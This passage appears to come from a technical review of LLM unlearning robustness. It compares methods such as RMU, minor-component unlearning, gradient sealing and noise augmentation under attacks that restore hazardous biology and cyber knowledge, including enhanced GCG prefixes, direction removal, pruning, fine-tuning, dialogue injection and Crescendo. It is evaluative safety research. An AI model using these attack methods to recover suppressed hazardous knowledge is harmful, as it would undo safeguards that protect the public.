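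A low score after retraining is harder to interpret than a high one, because the facts may still be in the weights. If an unlearning method hid each fact in its own part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

### Unlearning in the minor components

Some newer methods try to withstand such retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* starts from the principal components of a model's activations, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. The paper finds that existing methods mostly change the activations along the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes but much less of the change along the minor components.

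A simplified model of training predicts this pattern:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−γ · σ² · *n*)

Here σ² is the variance along a component, *n* is the number of retraining steps and γ is a constant. If retraining has reversed 99% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 4.5% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. On this formula alone, an attacker could reverse 99% of the change along the second component too, with a hundred times as many steps. The paper argues that more steps won't help in practice, because the minor components differ from text to text, so retraining on some facts gives no consistent signal for restoring others.

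The proposed remedy, minor-component unlearning, removes the average activation's direction and the top few components before computing the unlearning loss, so training acts only on what is left. The paper tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, both alone and combined with CIR, an existing technique that filters common directions out of the weight updates. MLP Breaking, in the last two rows, pushes the outputs of the multi-layer perceptrons to right angles with their original values. The original model scored 64.0% on these biology questions.

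| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU, minor components | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The change made almost no difference to RMU alone. It helped more when combined with CIR, but in the strongest setting CIR already accounted for most of the effect. The biology set has only 144 questions, so the held-out fifth contains about 29, and a three-point gap is weak evidence. In cybersecurity, minor-component unlearning lowered the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%, though another add-on, which looks for weights around which the loss is flat, reached 28.5%.

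In the paper's adaptive test, the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model to copy the original model's internal activations. The same attack undid unlearning by gradient ascent. On the held-out biology facts, it brought the best minor-component model to 28.0% and the same method without the minor-component change to 31.8%.

This attacker has more information than one who only retrains the model, but the attack wasn't consistently stronger. In cybersecurity, it brought the minor-component model to only 28.7%, lower than ordinary retraining did. Resisting this attack therefore adds little to the evidence. The paper leaves prompt attacks to future work.

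### Gradient sealing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to weaken the weight gradient. They want to release a model that is slow to learn a forbidden subject from fine-tuning, whether or not it knew the subject before.

Their method acts on gates inside the multi-layer perceptrons. A gate multiplies its input *h* by its weights *w* to get a number *u* and passes *u* through a curve called SiLU. The gradient for the gate's weights is

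*q* · φ′(*u*) · *h*

where φ′(*u*) is the slope of the curve at *u* and *q* stands for everything further along in the network. The slope is 0.5 at *u* = 0 but only about −0.0004 at *u* = −10. If *u* is far below zero on forbidden text, fine-tuning on that text hardly changes the gate's weights.

To choose which gates to target, the researchers briefly fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden text and record where *u* rises most. They then return to the original weights and train the model to push *u* below a threshold at those gates, while also applying an ordinary unlearning loss and a retain loss.

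This defends against fine-tuning, not against GCG. The slope φ′(*u*) also multiplies the part of the token gradient that passes through a sealed gate, but the text can still influence the loss through the other gates, attention, and the running hidden state, which bypasses the gates.

In practice, the sealing was partial. On Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, it reduced the average slope at the chosen gates by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on text the model should retain.

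On WMDP biology, the sealed version of Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% after 125 steps of fine-tuning on forget-set papers that the defence hadn't used. The undefended model scored 65.4% and plain RMU scored 34.8%. RMU's low score is hard to reconcile with the other fine-tuning results, in which a handful of examples undid RMU. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was at least five times lower here than in Che and colleagues' fine-tuning of all the weights. This attack didn't undo RMU, so it was probably too weak to show what sealing adds.

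The researchers also tested sealing on TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered. On Qwen3.5-2B, the sealed model reproduced less of the new text throughout the attack than the models it was compared with. But it started lower and the gap narrowed, so the researchers say the comparison doesn't establish uniformly slower learning.

On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the result depended on whether the defender had the attacker's data. After five passes through that data, the undefended model scored 90.9 on a measure of how readily a model reproduces a text. The sealed model scored 45.1 if the defender had used the same facts as the attacker, but 92.9 if the defender had used other facts about the same authors.

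## Why the same attack gives different scores on RMU models

Łucki and colleagues used enhanced GCG to raise the RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions. Two later studies ran the same attack on RMU versions of the same model and recovered much less. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports 30.9%, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports 36.4%. Someone who saw only the later scores might conclude that RMU had removed most of the knowledge.

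The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP biology. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost to unlearning that the attack restored.

| Study | RMU model | Original model | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Public release | 64.4 | 29.9 | 53.9 | 70% |
| Dang and colleagues | Their own | 64.5 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 8% |
| *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* | Public release | 65.9 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 14% |

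Dang and colleagues also built a prefix from cybersecurity material and tried it on the biology questions, where it gave a score of 27.4%. A prefix made for another subject is a weaker test, so 30.9% is the fairer figure to compare with the other two.

### What could explain the gap

Differences between the models can explain only part of the variation in scores. Dang and colleagues trained their own RMU model with the same layer, *c* and α as the public release, and their copy may have been harder to attack. But the other two studies attacked the same public weights, and their scores still differed by 17.5 points.

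The scoring rule alone also seems too small a factor to explain the difference. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* takes whichever of the four letters the model rates highest as its answer. Without an attack, the paper's scores for the original and the unlearned model are each within two points of those from Łucki and colleagues.

The prompt format could matter much more once a prefix is attached. One of Łucki and colleagues' prefixes scored about 20 points lower without the chat template, a drop larger than the gap between the two studies. If a team optimised a prefix in one format and scored it in another, the prefix could lose most of its effect.

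The number of searches probably matters too. Łucki and colleagues reported the best of many prefixes, while the later studies list one score per model. If one search in ten found a strong prefix, a team that ran 24 searches would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, compared with 10% for a team that ran a single search.

Dang and colleagues ran their search for 1,500 steps, which they call the standard protocol. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, by researchers at Bar-Ilan University, does not report how many steps its search ran. Its two-stage search was meant to depend less on the starting prefix, but a poor starting prefix may still have limited its results.

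Dang and colleagues attacked nine unlearning methods, and their results suggest that luck plays a large part. The models' biology scores ranged from 29.7% to 52.9% under enhanced GCG and from 55.1% to 64.8% under direction removal. Two of the models used NPO and differed only in the retain loss and its settings. Direction removal recovered about the same from both (62.4% and 61.0%), but enhanced GCG reached 32.2% on one and 52.9% on the other, a difference that the amount of knowledge left in the weights can't explain.

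The low scores are therefore consistent with the high one. One prefix raises the public RMU model's score to 53.9%, and a later search that misses this prefix doesn't make the model safer. The model that Dang and colleagues trained also still had the knowledge, since direction removal raised its score to 64.0% and pruning raised it to 57.7%. To find the cause of the gap, someone could score the best prefix from Łucki and colleagues in the Bar-Ilan setup, then repeat the Bar-Ilan search from many starting points and report the spread of scores.

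### How Adaptive RMU sets its target

Dang and colleagues got further with enhanced GCG on Adaptive RMU, which they raised from 29.4% to 43.9%. Plain RMU pushes all forget-set text towards a point at one fixed distance, *c*, from zero. Adaptive RMU calculates a separate distance for each text *x*:

*c*(*x*) = β · ‖h_old(*x*)‖

Here ‖h_old(*x*)‖ is the length of the text's hidden state in the original model. With β = 5, a hidden state of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and a hidden state of length 8 gets a target of length 40. Both targets point in the same direction *u*.

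*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* suggests that unlearning works when the target is longer than the original hidden state. Any β above 1 ensures this, even in the later layers where a fixed *c* of 6.5 is too short. The paper acknowledges that developers still have to choose β by trial and error, and it reports results for 5 after testing 2, 3, 5 and 10. However, the same β could be used for all layers, whereas *c* needs tuning at each layer.

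One step in the theory that GCG gets no gradient is weaker for Adaptive RMU. The derivation treats the target as constant, but Adaptive RMU's target has a length that depends on the text, so swapping a token could shift the target slightly. This probably helps an attacker little, because Zephyr rescales hidden states, which discards most differences in length. The 13-point gap between Adaptive RMU and plain RMU is also well within the spread among the nine models.

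The changing length makes no difference to direction removal, since all the targets still lie along *u*. It brought Adaptive RMU to 64.8%.

### Noise added to ordinary text

Dang and colleagues mainly studied a different weakness, the effect of a hazardous word in a harmless question. They took questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with the name of the virus SARS-CoV-2. This should make a question slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did improve, from 58.4% to 59.8%. But the RMU model fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, and Adaptive RMU from 56.7% to 43.3%. One of the NPO models fell further, from 55.8% to 29.4%.

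They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone trains into a model so that a certain trigger makes it misbehave. In an RMU model, hazardous words act as the trigger and the random vector as the response. The abrupt change that Łucki and colleagues saw at the first piece of "virulence" fits this comparison.

Dang Huu-Tien is the first author of both this paper and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, which states that RMU erases the unwanted knowledge. This paper, which came later, concludes instead that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase target knowledge".

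Their remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the retain loss. It adds a small random vector δ to the frozen copy's hidden states and draws a new δ for each text:

L_retain = E[ (1/*n*) Σ ‖h_new(*t*) − (h_old(*t*) + δ)‖² ]

Adding noise is meant to blur the boundary between ordinary and hazardous text, so that a single hazardous word has less effect on the model. With noise, the RMU model scored 52.3% on the altered MMLU questions and Adaptive RMU scored 56.6%. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to keep a model from overfitting, brought RMU to only about 49.5% and made Adaptive RMU worse.

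Why the noise helps RMU is less clear. Suppose a hidden state has the single value 3 in the frozen copy, and the noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average loss at a value *h* is then half the sum of (*h* − 4)² and (*h* − 2)², which equals (*h* − 3)² + 1. This is still lowest at 3, so on average the model is trained towards the same hidden states as without the noise. For RMU, any benefit must come from the extra randomness in individual training steps. With NPO, the noise passes through the frozen copy's later layers before it reaches the loss, so it can also change the average target.

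The paper's proof assumes that the finished model's hidden states contain fresh noise, but training adds noise only to the frozen copy, so the proof doesn't settle the question. Even if that assumption held, the probability that the noise cancels a hazardous word's effect would never exceed one half.

Nor does the noise reliably protect against attacks. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy in percent under attacks built from biology material.

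| Model | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Direction removal | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 30.9 | 64.0 | 57.7 |
| RMU with noise | 30.5 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 | 43.9 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| Adaptive RMU with noise | 31.3 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 56.1 |

The noise seems to make Adaptive RMU more resistant to enhanced GCG and plain RMU more vulnerable to it, but a different retain loss can shift the score by 20 points, so neither change means much. Adaptive RMU's score did drop again when Dang and colleagues built the attacks using cybersecurity material, from 41.3% without noise to 34.2% with it. Direction removal based on the same material still raised plain RMU to 61.2% in biology, so a direction computed from one subject can undo most of the unlearning in the other.

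Fine-tuning recovered knowledge faster from the models trained with noise than from the others. Dang and colleagues suspect that the noise smooths the loss and so makes fine-tuning easier.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Dang and colleagues compare their method to sharpness-aware unlearning, which smooths the loss around the model's weights, not around its hidden states. At each step, training looks for the small change to the weights that would do most to undo the forgetting, then adjusts the weights so that even this change does little:

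min over θ of max over *v* of L_forget(θ + *v*), with ‖*v*‖ ≤ ρ

Here *v* is the change to the weights and ρ is the limit on its size. The method targets relearning, because a few steps of fine-tuning move the weights only a short distance.

A jailbreak changes the input text, not the weights, so protection against fine-tuning doesn't necessarily protect against jailbreaks. In the earlier S-shaped illustration, sharpness-aware training might keep the noise strong after small changes to the weight *a*, while a prefix could still easily lower the hazard score, *z*.

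Any claim that sharpness-aware unlearning also resists jailbreaks therefore needs its own tests. One low score under enhanced GCG would be weak support because the results vary so much. It would be more convincing to run many searches on models with and without the sharpness-aware step and compare the best prefix found for each.

### Five methods under three prompt attacks

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* introduces WMDP++, an extension of WMDP that adds attacks and a check for damage to neighbouring knowledge. The Bar-Ilan researchers applied it to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, each unlearned in five ways. Besides RMU and NPO, they used:

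- ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that would show expertise in the unwanted subject
- SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no frozen reference model
- OrthoGrad, which removes from each unlearning update the part that would interfere with text the model should keep

Alongside enhanced GCG, they ran two attacks that need no access to the weights. Dialogue injection puts the question after an invented conversation in which the model has already agreed to help. Crescendo leads up to the question over several turns.

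For the damage check, GPT-5.2 wrote 100 safe expert-level questions in each subject, on topics close to the hazardous ones. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The original Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly, compared with 69% on WMDP, so the new questions may be easier or contain clues to the answer, though they can still reveal severe damage.

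The table gives the biology results for Llama-3-8B in percent. "Worst attack" is the highest accuracy that any of the three attacks reached.

| Method | No attack | Worst attack | MMLU | Safe related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
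| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

Before the attacks, RMU, SimNPO and OrthoGrad looked about equally effective. Under attack, OrthoGrad and SimNPO regained most of the lost accuracy, but RMU regained almost none. Enhanced GCG recovered the most accuracy for all five methods, and the other two attacks recovered none for OrthoGrad.

On Zephyr-7B, Crescendo raised the ELM model's WMDP score from 26.6% to 54.1%, more than enhanced GCG did. Placing harmless biology questions and their answers before each WMDP question raised it slightly more, to 55.8%. These worked examples also raised the model's score on safe related questions from 28% to 93%, so most of the apparent collateral damage was suppression too. The same examples pushed the RMU models' scores closer to 25%.

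### Whether RMU erased the knowledge from Llama-3

The paper concludes that RMU on Llama-3-8B "maintains robust erasure", on the grounds that no attack should be able to recover knowledge that a model has truly lost. That premise may be right, but a model may still have knowledge that three attacks fail to recover.

On Zephyr-7B, WMDP++ also ranks RMU as the most robust of the five methods, with 36.4% under the strongest attack. But enhanced GCG had already recovered 53.9% from the same weights, 17.5 percentage points more than any attack in WMDP++. That score would place RMU level with ELM as the least robust. The Llama model has no comparable earlier result, so its 28.1% could be too low by a similar amount or more.

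All three attacks also work through the prompt. On the chat version of Llama-3-8B, Che and colleagues had recovered far more knowledge from the RMU model by changing its internals than by prompting it. The Bar-Ilan researchers did not try fine-tuning, pruning or direction removal, any of which could have contradicted their interpretation.

Their RMU model was also badly damaged. It lost a third of its MMLU accuracy and answered the safe related questions no better than chance. The cybersecurity version resisted every attack, but it scored 23.0% on MMLU, which is no better than chance.

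The training settings may be the reason. For Llama-3-8B in biology, the researchers report α = 5 and *c* = 30. If this α is the usual weight on the retain loss, it is one-seventieth of the lowest value Li and colleagues used. With α = 5, the small shift in the earlier example would add only 0.2 to the loss instead of 48, so the loss would do little to stop training from changing how the model processes ordinary text.

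This kind of damage could make a prefix attack fail even if the facts survive in the model. If training also scrambled how the model processes much of the ordinary text, the model may have no working way to process the question that a prefix could restore.

Some of the scores may come from models whose answers no longer depended on the questions. With worked examples in the prompt, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama-3-8B both scored exactly 24.67% in biology. The simplest explanation is that both gave the same letter every time.

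Damage can't be the whole explanation, however. SimNPO lowered Llama's MMLU score even more than RMU did, and its score on the safe related questions almost as much, yet enhanced GCG brought the SimNPO model to 60.1%. RMU does seem harder to undo with a prefix, at least with this search. But the SimNPO result means that a model can fail on an entire subject and still have the hazardous facts in its weights. Deeb and Roger found the same in a badly damaged RMU model.

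In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of mainly gradient-based methods, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which a model has truly forgotten only if it is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They find no method that reliably meets this standard, and they consider true forgetting the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge. The WMDP++ evidence falls well short of the standard because it includes no retrained model for comparison.

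### Enhanced GCG on models trained to avoid toxic text

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* uses enhanced GCG to test whether a model can be made to write toxic text again. Its method, REPO, trains on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. A small second network predicts from the hidden states whether each token belongs to a toxic or harmless continuation, and the language model learns to make the two indistinguishable. A retain loss keeps its predictions on the harmless text close to the original model's.

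The table shows results for GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The scores run from 0 to 1 and estimate how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. The original model scored 0.513.

| Method | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Direction removal | Fine-tuning on 10 toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.294 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.347 | 0.335 | 0.377 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.660 | 0.315 | 0.357 |
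| RMU | 0.363 | 0.389 | 0.525 | 0.463 |

REPO has the lowest score in every column, but enhanced GCG's failure on it is weak evidence that the toxic features are gone. The attack also barely raised the RMU model's toxicity, even though direction removal made that model as toxic as the original. Direction removal and fine-tuning did bring back some of the REPO model's toxicity.

The DPO model became more toxic under enhanced GCG than the original model was without an attack. Recovery can't explain all of that increase, so the prefix must also provoke toxic text directly. This makes toxicity a poorer test of hidden knowledge than accuracy on WMDP.

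On Gemma-2B, a newer Google model, direction removal changed each method's score by at most 0.004. Enhanced GCG raised RMU's score only from 0.356 to 0.358. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the score to 0.579, above the original model's 0.486, so the examples may have taught the model new toxicity as well as restoring the old.
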